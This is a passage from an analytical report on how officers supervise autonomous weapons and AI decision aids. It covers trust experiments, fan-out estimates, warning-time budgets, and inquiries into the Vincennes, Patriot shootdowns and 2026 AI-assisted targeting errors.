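Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often has a sensitivity of 0. The averages from Mercado's experiment give a sensitivity of roughly 0.8 for the basic display and 2.1 for the fullest.

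Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that an attractive display led people to accept 90% of right recommendations and 67% of wrong ones, compared with 76% and 45% on the basic display. They would rely on the machine much more, and might well report more trust in a questionnaire. But their sensitivity would still be about 0.8, and if the machine were wrong in three missions out of eight, the share of correct decisions would rise only from 68% to 69%.

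*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of software that detects attacks on drones, uses a similar safeguard. It compares operators' decisions before and after they see an explanation, and treats abandoning a correct judgement to follow wrong advice as a sign of over-reliance. This avoids the problem in the West Point aircraft experiment, where the count of rejected advice included people who had nothing to change.

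### More information on a small screen

Experiments on whether fuller displays slow people down have had mixed results. Decision time stayed the same in Mercado's experiment, rose in the one by Stowers and colleagues, and fell in the one by Tatasciore and colleagues. Helldin and colleagues found that information about sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly, but also slowed their decisions and increased their workload.

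When a supervisor has a deadline, the time it takes to read a detailed screen can cancel its benefit. Suppose a soldier with a basic screen spots 55% of the sentry's mistakes and always reacts in time, while a soldier with a detailed screen spots 81% but sometimes reacts too late. The second soldier stops more mistakes only if he is late for less than about 32% of the ones he spots (1 − 55 ÷ 81).

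Pictures can save operators reading time. Chen and colleagues describe a map on which the vehicles that can arrive soonest have the largest icons, and unsuitable vehicles look faint. An operator can see at a glance why the software did not send the nearest vehicle. They also describe a single icon that combines five kinds of evidence about trust and risk. It takes up little space, but it has so many possible combinations of colours and positions that users would struggle to remember them. Because it requires training, such an icon is a poor choice for a platoon that has only just received the weapon.

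Numbers on a display can also mislead. An improvement in accuracy from 95% to 99% looks slight, but it cuts mistakes from five in a hundred to one. Chen and colleagues recommend presenting military outcomes as chances of success instead of failure, because people tend to take more risks when they are trying to avoid a loss. That may suit a choice between routes, but for a weapon that could fire on a returning patrol, "95% success" hides the outcome the officer most needs to think about.

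### Pilots and displays that adapt

Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, studied people closer to the military users of such systems. In an F-16 simulator, 14 pilots with military backgrounds and 14 people with almost no flying experience directed four uncrewed aircraft against enemy air defences. A tablet showed the level of confidence, based on the combined sensor readings, that each of five possible targets was real. Participants could check the readings from each aircraft, decided which targets to attack, and learned after each decision whether it had been right. They also rated their trust from 1 to 5 during the mission, on a scale that blinked if they had not used it for 45 seconds.

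Trust averaged 3.8 in missions where the recommendations were all good or good at first, and 2.4 where they were all bad or bad at first. In one mission the first three recommendations were good and the last two bad, but trust was not significantly lower than in a mission where all five were good. Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchors trust. The averages could hide a fall in trust late in the mission, but the result still suggests a danger for a lieutenant who watches the sentry perform well at dusk and then relies on it in the dark.

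CAE, the company behind the study, wants to build displays that measure a pilot's trust and adjust what they show when trust is too high or too low. The display in this study did not adapt. The team also tried to detect changes in trust with a wrist sensor, but lost much of the data because the simulator's metal shell interrupted the signal. Heart rate differed slightly around the moments when pilots learned whether they had been right, but this is far from measuring trust, since a pilot's heart rate may change for many other reasons.

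Even if the display measured an officer's trust perfectly, it would also need information on how far the weapon could be trusted at that moment. A simple warning that the sentry's accuracy has fallen after dark would not require measuring the officer's trust.

Adaptation can also make a display harder to understand. *SafeSpect* (2025) tested a headset that overlaid information on the pilot's view during drone inspections. Participants rated their situation awareness higher with the adaptive display but rated the non-adaptive version better on safety. The researchers suggest explaining why information appears or disappears, though this would add back some of the clutter that adaptation removes.

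For remotely supervised ships, *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) proposes adjusting the detail, timing and form of explanations to the risk and the operator's condition. It also found that explanations improve understanding more consistently than they improve trust. This is not a disadvantage for weapons, because an officer who understands a weapon better may have good reason to trust it less.

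### Students in place of officers

None of these experiments appears to have included serving junior officers. Students took part in Boyce's squad-robot study, both planning studies and the Australian study. The pilots in the F-16 simulator were 50 years old on average, and all used the same display. The Israeli replica experiment tested explanations on military personnel, but those explanations were part of advice about strikes.

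This limits the findings in ways that are hard to predict. Officers know more about tactics than students do, so they may be better at spotting a bad reason. They may also need fewer reasons, and then the extra text would mainly slow them down, as Wright's second experiment suggests. A lieutenant, especially one who supervises several systems, will also have less attention to spare for a screen than a student in a laboratory. The tasks also differ from supervising an autonomous weapon. The squad robot acted by itself but was unarmed, and in the planning studies nothing happened until a student chose a plan.

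Professional users may also judge explanations by professional standards that students cannot apply. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, asked air traffic controllers about software that directs aircraft. The controllers found explanations somewhat helpful and considered them an essential foundation for trust. But their trust also depended on whether they could make sense of the explanations during live operations, and whether the software's decisions matched those a competent controller would make.

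## How many systems an officer can supervise, and how fast

An explanation on a screen is useful only if an officer has time to read it and act before the weapon fires. An officer supervising several weapons has even less time, because looking at one means neglecting the others. Interface design affects how many weapons an officer can supervise and whether the officer can stop one in time.

### The fan-out estimate

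In robotics, fan-out is the number of machines that one person can operate effectively at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, estimate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to deal with it, which includes thinking as well as pressing buttons. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, write the formula as:

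fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

In an invented example, a soldier can leave a patrol robot alone for 100 seconds and must then spend 20 seconds on it. In those 100 seconds the soldier can attend to five other robots, which makes six in all. If a better interface halves the attention each robot needs to 10 seconds, the same soldier can handle (100 ÷ 10) + 1 = 11 robots, even though the robots are no more capable than before.

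Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, tested the idea with simulated robots that searched mazes. People raced in groups of eight for cash prizes, each with 18 robots available. With the most capable robots, they kept an average of 5.11 moving at once. When the researchers lowered the screen's resolution, so that people had to scroll to see the whole maze, the average fell 22%, to 3.97. The robots' abilities mattered even more, since people kept an average of only 1.46 of the simplest type moving on the full screen. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that Squire, Trafton and Parasuraman also found that interface design greatly affected how many robots one person could control.

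Researchers still use the estimate to plan experiments. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for drone fleets, calculated that each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Taking over a drone by hand, after a collision warning or the loss of satellite positioning, took about 38 seconds, including five to work out what was happening. If every intervention took that long, one pilot could manage about seven drones (263 ÷ 38). Other interventions took different amounts of time, and the researchers chose to test fleets of 5, 10 and 15.

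### Assumptions that fail in combat

Each patrol robot takes 20 of every 120 seconds, so six would keep a soldier busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Capping the soldier's busy time at 70% lowers the limit from six robots to four, or from eleven to seven with the better interface. A lieutenant who can spare only a quarter of their attention from the platoon could handle one robot with the first interface and two with the better one.

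The robots must also need help at different times. In combat they may all need it at once, because a single attack or jammed radio channel can affect them all. Olsen and Goodrich expect the attention each robot needs to rise with the number of robots, since the person has more to remember. Faster robots also leave the person less time. In Olsen and Wood's mazes, people kept an average of 4.44 robots of one type moving, but only 1.62 when the robots went five times as fast.

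A sentry weapon's neglect time, the period it can be left unattended, may last only until the next person approaches, even if the weapon has worked without trouble for a long time. If it mistakes a returning patrol for attackers, it will fire, whereas a search robot that meets an obstacle can stop and wait for instructions.

Trust also affects the estimate, because users who distrust a robot step in sooner. If the soldier returns to each patrol robot after 40 seconds, although it could have worked alone for 100, fan-out falls from six to three. If the soldier trusts the robots too much and returns only after 200 seconds, fan-out appears to rise to 11, the same as with the better interface. A researcher who counted only how many robots people kept in use could mistake overtrust for good design.

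### The time available to stop a weapon

A supervisor can prevent a shot only if the time left in this sum is above zero:

time left = time from warning to firing − (time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to transmit the order)

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into parts that resemble these four steps: finding the robot that needs attention, recalling its situation, solving the problem and giving the command. In their experience, giving the command was a minor part of that time when people ran several robots.

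The table compares two settings of the invented sentry weapon. After the weapon classifies someone as an attacker and alerts the soldier at the console, it waits 12 seconds to fire in one setting and four seconds, as in the earlier example, in the other. The soldier's times are also invented, and the tablet has no delay.

| | Slow setting | Fast setting |
|---|---|---|
| Warning to firing | 12 seconds | 4 seconds |
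| Notice the warning | 3 | 3 |
| Understand who is in the picture | 3 | 3 |
| Decide | 2 | 2 |
| Press the button and transmit the order | 1 | 1 |
| Time left | 3 seconds | −5 seconds |

With the slow setting, the soldier can save the patrol with three seconds to spare. With the fast setting, the soldier would press the stop button too late to prevent the first shot, but might prevent later ones. Even if the button took no time to use, the soldier would be four seconds late. A soldier who was already watching the screen and needed no time to notice the warning would still be two seconds late.

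The platoon could choose the slow setting, but the delay would also help real attackers. At five metres a second, a running attacker covers 40 metres in the extra eight seconds. Another solution is an earlier warning, for example when a figure first comes into view. If neither is possible, the lieutenant has to prevent mistakes before activation by limiting where and when the weapon may fire.

Deadlines also limit how many weapons a soldier can supervise. The fan-out formula gives an estimate of 401 sentries per soldier if each needs nine seconds of attention after an hour alone (3,600 ÷ 9 + 1). But if two sentries on the slow setting gave warnings at the same moment, the soldier would finish with the first after nine seconds and be six seconds late for the second.

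### Why people watch a reliable machine less

The three seconds for noticing a warning assume that the soldier is paying attention. Cummings and Mitchell point out that an operator who doesn't realise a machine needs help may take anything from seconds to minutes to find out. This can happen to someone who is too busy, but also to someone who is bored or complacent. They therefore added wait time to the formula, to cover such lapses as well as queues of problems:

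fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1

For the patrol robots, a delay of 20 seconds in noticing problems would change the results considerably.

| Interface | Interaction time | Wait time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 seconds | 0 | 6 |
| Easier | 10 seconds | 0 | 11 |
| Original | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 3.5 |
| Easier | 10 seconds | 20 seconds | 4.3 |

The easier interface adds five robots when the soldier notices every problem at once, but less than one when noticing takes 20 seconds.

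Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula with a simulator in which one person supervised four drones attacking enemy air defences. The drones followed planned routes, and the operator changed the plan when something unexpected happened. Including wait times reduced the predicted number of drones a person could handle by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. They also studied a highly automated version based on management by exception, in which a person steps in only when something needs correcting. This should have removed most of the queues, but lapses of awareness still lowered the predicted number by 36%.

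The automated version comes closest to supervising an autonomous weapon, and it suggests that noticing remains a problem even with automation. However, operators always had four drones, so the calculated predictions for other numbers of drones were not tested.

Supervisors have little reason to keep watching a weapon that rarely makes mistakes. If ten people approach a sentry weapon each day and it is right 95% of the time, it makes a mistake about every two days. If two soldiers share the watch, each sees a mistake about every four days. At 99% accuracy, each sees one about every 20 days, after far more hours in which nothing went wrong. This may help explain the pattern Lyell and Coiera reported of more errors with consistently accurate automation.

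Paying less attention to a more accurate weapon can be reasonable, because a soldier usually has other work to do. Suppose the sentry is 95% accurate and the soldiers miss 40% of its mistakes. Of every hundred decisions, five are wrong and two of those take effect. At 99% accuracy, the soldiers could miss 90% of the mistakes and the platoon would still be safer, with 0.9 wrong decisions per hundred taking effect. But a small improvement in accuracy can make the platoon less safe if the soldiers' attention drops too much. If accuracy rose only to 96% and the soldiers then missed 60% of the mistakes, 2.4 wrong decisions per hundred would take effect.

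Alarms can help an officer who has looked away, but an alarm that sounds only when the software's confidence is low will not sound for mistakes made with high confidence. An alarm before every shot would let the officer catch those mistakes if it left enough time. But too many alarms add to the officer's workload through interruptions. According to the review *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018), people perform worse when their workload is very high or very low, so removing as much work as possible would not solve the problem.

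Sharing supervision may also help. In *Improving Human Performance Using Mixed Granularity of Control in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (2019), 28 people worked in teams with eight real robots through an augmented-reality app. The researchers concluded that strict specialisation may not be the best way to keep operators engaged, because some overlap gives them flexibility and more trust in one another. In a platoon, the lieutenant and the soldier at the console could each have a view of the systems and a stop button. They would still need to agree who was watching, or each might rely on the other to do it.

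### One commander and about a hundred vehicles

The most ambitious field trials took place in the OFFSET programme of DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for experimental technology. Teams sent swarms of small drones and ground robots into mock towns on army bases. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can. They studied one team at the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. On the main days of the study, a single commander had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones that responded to the same controls.

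The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table, which they could turn, move and enlarge with hand controllers. The commander gave orders, such as to watch a building, instead of steering vehicles. The software then chose suitable vehicles nearby, which planned their own routes. With prepared plans, the commander could send out dozens at once. Sounds alerted the commander to hazards and to disabled vehicles, and a synthetic voice announced failed tasks.

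This interface avoids much of the fan-out limit because an order to ten vehicles need not take longer to give than an order to one. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, designed to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commanders' workload every five seconds from their heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and from the noise in the room. On a scale from 0 to 100, they counted 60 or more as overload. This happened in 377 of 12,181 estimates, or 3.1%. (The published 3.2% apparently comes from dividing by the estimates without overload.)

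The overload came in bursts. On the day official visitors watched, the commander launched as many vehicles as possible, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were in the overload range. But the longest overload of the exercise, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came on another day, when the radio network was failing and the team had switched to just 30 simulated vehicles. The commander was trying to issue orders while the system kept breaking down. At that point, the number of vehicles seems to have mattered less than how much the software left for a person to fix.

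The commanders' accounts support this. One felt "red lined" when the software could not reliably choose vehicles and the commander had to pick each one by hand. During one shift, the same commander had to launch only simulated drones from a list that also included real ones, knowing a wrong choice could endanger the safety crew. At another time, the vehicles' positions reached the headset at least half a minute late. "We were flying blind," the commander said. With that delay, the sentry's 12-second warning would appear at least 18 seconds after the shot.

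Only two people served as commanders, and both had helped to develop the system. Watching a swarm is largely visual work, but the headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers used a model to estimate visual workload. The noise meter malfunctioned on every shift, and stress seems to have raised some of the estimates. Other members of the team changed batteries, watched for accidents and relayed messages, so the commander did not run the operation alone.

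The task was also much easier to supervise than a weapon would be, because the vehicles only had to read printed tags that stood for enemies and civilians. Adams and colleagues expect that less certain identification could raise the workload. They measured the commanders' workload but didn't measure how many of the swarm's mistakes the commanders caught. The interface let a commander direct a hundred vehicles around a town without attending to individual people, but checking a hundred decisions to fire would require that attention.

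### Sudden changes

Two experiments from 2026 also suggest that surprises are stressful for a supervisor. In *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios*, 18 volunteers worked with a group of robots through an interface that included a language model. The volunteers' heart rate and skin conductance, both signs of stress, rose when the robots lacked something they needed and the volunteer had to find another solution, but stayed fairly steady when the robots could carry out a task at once.

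Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour. When the number of drones changed by two or four from one clip to the next, accuracy showed no clear pattern. When the number rose by eight or more, accuracy fell. After small decreases, people tended to report a higher workload than when the number had stayed the same, as if the effort of the previous clip had not worn off.

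Software could easily report a missing drone, as Hunt and colleagues acknowledge, and their viewers had no other duties. But a lieutenant could also face a sudden increase in the number of systems to supervise, for example when taking over the weapons of a neighbouring platoon whose leader has been wounded. Handing the weapons over a few at a time, if the situation allowed, might prevent some mistakes.

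### Ease of use as part of monitoring

The Australian cadets rated ease of use as less of a barrier to trust than the ability to monitor a weapon, but monitoring depends partly on ease of use. To monitor the sentry, a soldier must notice a warning, understand the picture and send an order, and a more usable interface can shorten each step. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, argues that an interface can be an effective means of control only if it is highly usable and its operators are properly trained. Officers who want good monitoring therefore need a usable interface, even if they rate ease of use as less important.

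Fan-out depends on how easily officers notice problems as well as how easily they work the controls. With a 20-second delay in noticing problems, halving the interaction time raised the patrol robots' fan-out from 3.5 to 4.3. An alarm that cut the delay to five seconds would raise it from 3.5 to five, even with the original controls. But officers who try a tablet for ten minutes at a demonstration will probably judge its menus and buttons, and may never learn how quickly it would alert them to a problem after three quiet hours.

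An easy interface could also make inattention worse. A soldier who has little to do may look away more often, and may assume from a tidy screen that all is well. If the easier interface lengthened the delay in noticing from 20 seconds to 30, its advantage would disappear: 100 ÷ (10 + 30) + 1 = 3.5, the same as with the original. At 40 seconds, the soldier could handle only three robots. The supervision studies did not test whether easier controls make people look away for that much longer, so the size of this risk is unknown.

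Designers could make the sentry easy to stop but require some effort to leave it running. Making all the controls harder to use would also make the soldier slower to stop the weapon. The sentry might switch to safe unless the soldier answered a question every ten minutes, such as how many people were in view. A bare "confirm" button would be less useful, since a tired soldier could press it without looking. The platoon would lose the sentry's protection if the soldier was wounded or too busy to answer, so the lieutenant would need a second person who could take over. If each answer took ten seconds, the checks would take less than 2% of a soldier's time for one sentry and 10% for six.

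## What systems in service have shown

Air defence crews have supervised highly automated weapons in combat for decades, and their worst mistakes have led to detailed inquiries. In 1988 an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 American missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. Investigators found faults in displays and controls, but training, poor communications and the crews' assumptions also contributed. Fighter pilots have come to trust an automatic system that can take control of their aircraft, although it gives them almost nothing to operate.

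### The USS Vincennes and the airliner

On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles at it about seven minutes after it took off. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, 290 people died.

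The ship's Aegis system combined radar, computers and missiles. It tracked the airliner, but the crew decided what the aircraft was and whether to fire, so in this case Aegis worked as a decision-support system. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compares the system's recordings with what the crew remembered.

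| | Aegis recordings | What crew members reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude around the time of firing | About 12,000 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | About 380 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | A type that any aircraft can send | A military code linked to Iranian F-14s |

The captain and his senior officers followed the battle on large screens, which could not show altitude in real time. Each console also had a small readout that included altitude and would have shown the airliner climbing throughout. But a petty officer kept announcing that the aircraft was descending. The officer who advised the captain on air defence passed this on without checking the readout in front of him. He later testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable.

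The operator probably received the false military code because the control had a hidden second step. When an operator selected an aircraft on the screen, the equipment picked up identification signals from the aircraft's position at that moment. The operator then had to move this reception zone by hand as the aircraft flew on. The operator kept the airliner selected for almost 90 seconds without moving the zone, so it stayed near Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft on the ground may have sent the code.

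Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, wrote that the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it had been decisive, because the aircraft was heading for the ship, had ignored its warnings, and could also have attacked from the higher altitude. Rear Admiral Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data.

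Fogarty recommended adding an option to show altitude on the large screens, and asked the Navy to find a way for the listening zone to follow the selected aircraft. Crowe also wanted the displays to separate crucial information from the rest.

Better screens might not have been enough. A Navy medical team suggested that the petty officer, under stress, had unconsciously made the data fit the attack he expected. Someone in that state could also misread a large screen, although more people would have had a chance to correct him. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby American ship that was not fighting the gunboats, judged the same aircraft to be no threat, partly because it would not pass close to him.

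Stress is one reason some officers favour more autonomy. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, Deptula (2024) argues that software could misidentify fewer targets because time pressure and lack of sleep do not affect it. The Vincennes case supports this only in part, because Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude correctly when people got it wrong but could not tell an airliner from a fighter.

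In the altitude error, the officers believed a colleague over the machine, so this was not automation bias either. A lieutenant who hears about the sentry weapon only from the soldier at the console could make the same mistake.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each shot. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it, so it works much like the sentry. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army's research laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s when he wrote *Patriot Wars* (2017). He explains that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He considers the mode unsuitable for the lower, more crowded airspace that Patriot covers.

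In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives several contributing causes, including these:

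- The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world, and the descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's identification equipment did not reply, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit did not show.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about other air traffic.
- The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, and had practised little on false alarms.

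(The British inquiry calls the battery's operation "autonomous", but this means that it was working largely cut off from its headquarters. The crew launched the missile.)

The crew had about a minute to decide, five times as long as the invented sentry allows on its slow setting. But the radar showed a missile coming straight at them, and they had little other information to check that against. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Extra time to stop a weapon therefore helps most when the supervisor has some reason to use it.

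After this accident, commanders kept Patriot launchers on standby so they could take a second look before any shot, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode. Radar interference then produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and an officer at battalion level gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer only meant to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that a battery in automatic mode would fire as soon as a launcher was ready. The battery fired an interceptor. There was no ballistic missile to hit, but the interceptor's seeker picked up a US Navy F/A-18, and it destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

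The standby setting was a safeguard that added effort on purpose. It failed because the step meant to give people time to think also started the attack.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green write in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that humans kept the final decision to fire in both shootdowns and trusted the wrong signals from their radars. That fits the Tornado shootdown. But if Hawley's more detailed account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, nobody knowingly decided to fire, although someone could still have aborted the missile in flight. On that account, the F/A-18 shootdown is the closest of these cases to a failure in supervising an autonomous weapon.

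### Why operators trusted Patriot too much

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight successes and one probable success. Its other two engagements, 18% of the total of 11, were mistakes in which it shot down friendly aircraft. These losses seem rare when compared with the number of missions coalition aircraft flew over the same 30 days, which was about 41,000, or 20,500 for each aircraft Patriot shot down.

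An officer who knew only the first figure could badly overtrust the system at the moment it reported a missile. Even a very low rate of false alarms can produce a large share of wrong shots when friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles. The same would apply to a sentry on a track that hundreds of villagers use for every attacker. (Neither figure measures Patriot's accuracy exactly, since many flights never came near a battery.)

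Training made the problem worse. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), an Army briefing said Patriot's tactical control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of their skill at keeping track of everything in the air. These officers are often lieutenants, so the finding applies to junior officers. Hawley adds that the Army reduced its crews' training and experience after the 1991 Gulf War, and that the training emphasised rote drills.

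A general who asked Hawley's laboratory for help described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Experiments on supervision also suggest that people lose track of what a machine is doing when they rarely have to intervene, but few of these experiments last close to 24 hours.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to Patriot's software, displays and training. It also recommended better identification equipment and links between air defence systems. The Army later added checks on decisions to fire and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests of new software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

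After the second shootdown, the Air Force immediately went to the other extreme and barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so the rule left Patriot largely unusable for the rest of the war. No more missiles came, but if they had, people could have died because of the restriction.

Ramos, the former Ranger platoon leader, accepts that autonomous weapons may work in uncluttered places such as the sky, but not in close combat on the ground. The Patriot shootdowns suggest that Ramos may be too optimistic about the sky. A sentry weapon's task is harder because people on the ground can hide, carry ambiguous objects and behave unpredictably.

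### A system that pilots learned to trust

The US Air Force began installing an automatic ground collision avoidance system in its F-16 fighters in 2014. If the system calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot does not react in time, it takes control, rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up, then hands control back. The pilot can override it. The Air Force credits the system with saving several pilots.

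Test pilots' trust depended on the system almost never activating unnecessarily, flying the recovery much as they would have, and proving reliable in demonstrations. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of pilots' trust in automation in which one pilot said a single mistake would probably make pilots switch a system off. Pilots who switched it off would lose its protection.

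The test pilots flew the system before it had a record in ordinary squadrons, so saved aircraft cannot explain their early trust. Later pilots also had that record, and a colleague's survival is persuasive evidence. But saves do not show how often the system activates unnecessarily or fails to act. The override probably also helped, since a pilot who can refuse a recovery risks less by leaving the system on. The available accounts do not separate these influences. Niedober et al. (2014) also studied how culture and organisation affected trust in the system.

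Ease of use had little to do with trust in the system, because the pilot does not have to set targets, read explanations or watch a screen for hours. Trust grew mainly from how the system behaved, which fits the Australian cadets' view that reliable decisions matter more than easy controls.

The case carries over to weapons only in part. Unlike an enemy, the ground is never in disguise, and most pilots want to avoid it under almost any circumstances. An unnecessary recovery interrupts a flight, and the pilot feels it at once and can resist it. An unnecessary shot by the sentry may kill someone, and a lieutenant may not learn of it until morning.

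Military personnel do not always trust systems that perform well. Horowitz and colleagues describe a survey by Schneider and MacDonald in which the ground controllers who direct air strikes tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones. The controllers believed that pilots who shared the danger would perform better, though there was no evidence for this. Other military personnel dispute the finding and say that troops are learning to trust drones.

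### AI-supported targeting in 2026

In the 2026 war with Iran, US forces used AI to prepare intelligence and select targets. These systems advised people and did not fire weapons. On the first day of the war, a US strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. Keating (2026) writes in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that outdated data probably caused the strike, but that the role of Maven, the military's AI command software, remains uncertain.

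Keating also cites a Bloomberg report that the school was one of 1,000 targets US forces struck that day with Maven's help. Palantir, which makes Maven, later changed the software to recheck the underlying intelligence before making recommendations. This suggests that the company saw a weakness, but it does not prove that the weakness caused the strike.

A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but people may have had longer to check each target, because many can work at once and they may have approved some targets long before. Oliverio reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-assisted decisions. Their concern is reasonable, but it does not establish how long anyone spent checking the school.

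In another reported error, an analyst using AI misidentified the cargo of a Chinese ship, according to a CNN report that Keating summarises. The US military believed the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme, so it prepared to board the ship. Military planes were already in the air when someone discovered the mistake. One of CNN's sources believed the incident had "almost started a war".

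Keating calls this a textbook example of automation bias, but that is an inference, because CNN's report does not explain how the analyst used AI. The analyst may have trusted a false answer, but might also have asked a poor question or supplied bad data. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford's Hoover Institution, told Keating's publication that some officers failed to report uncertainty long before AI. She thinks AI makes it easier to feel confident without seeing where the information came from.

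If Schneider is right, software that showed its sources might have helped the analyst, but not necessarily the commanders, who may have seen only the finished report. A warning on one person's screen has to reach the person who makes the decision. On the Vincennes, too, the correct altitude was available at the consoles, but a colleague gave the captain a false one.

### What the rules require of an interface

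The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, that give transparent feedback on status, and that provide clear procedures for activation and deactivation. The 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on September 3, 2026, so a newer version may change these requirements.

The three shootdowns happened before the directive was first issued in 2012, so they cannot show how well its requirements work, but they suggest which mistakes the requirements might prevent.

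| Requirement | Vincennes | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained operators can understand the interface | The listening zone misled its operator | The missile symbol was clear but wrong | The officer misjudged what "ready" would do |
| Feedback on status | The large screens lacked altitude | The Tornado's cockpit did not show that its identification equipment had failed | The officer may not have known that the batteries were in automatic mode |
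| Clear activation and deactivation | Not a known cause | Not a known cause | Making a launcher ready also started the attack |

The requirements could have helped most with the F/A-18, where a message warning that the battery would fire as soon as a launcher was ready might have stopped the order. They would have helped less with the Tornado, because a Patriot display could meet all three and still clearly present a wrong classification. Meeting the requirements is worthwhile but not sufficient, because none of them explicitly requires a display to show how uncertain a classification is or to leave enough time to intervene.

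The experience with Patriot also supports Puscas's point that a usable interface is not enough without proper training, since crews who had learned to trust the system without question had little reason to use whatever control they had.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva have considered broader safeguards. Deptula quotes a March 2019 summary of five ways autonomous technologies could reduce risks to civilians, including weapons that deactivate themselves and measures that reduce the need to fire immediately in self-defence. None of the five directly concerns the operator's screen, but reducing the need to fire immediately could have mattered in the Tornado case, because a crew that could safely wait might have seen the track change.

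Rules also have little effect if armies can satisfy them on paper. US air defence systems operated for about 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody clearly defined. Officials maintained that their systems met the requirement even when human control meant little more than having someone at the console.

The phrase "readily understandable" could become just as meaningless unless testers measure it. They could stop an exercise at random moments and ask each lieutenant what the sentry will do next if nobody touches it, and what each button would do. A similar question about the launchers might have exposed the misunderstanding that led to the F/A-18 being shot down.

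### What accident inquiries leave out

Inquiries usually begin after something has gone wrong. The Vincennes's large screens also lacked altitude on the days when the ship did not shoot down an airliner. To estimate how much this omission raised the risk, investigators would need to know how often crews made similar mistakes with and without altitude on the large screens. Near misses would help, but they leave fewer records. Hawley mentions only anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot's automatic mode in 1991.

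Famous successes are an equally selective sample. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. His decision shows that a person can catch a machine's error, but it doesn't show how often people do.

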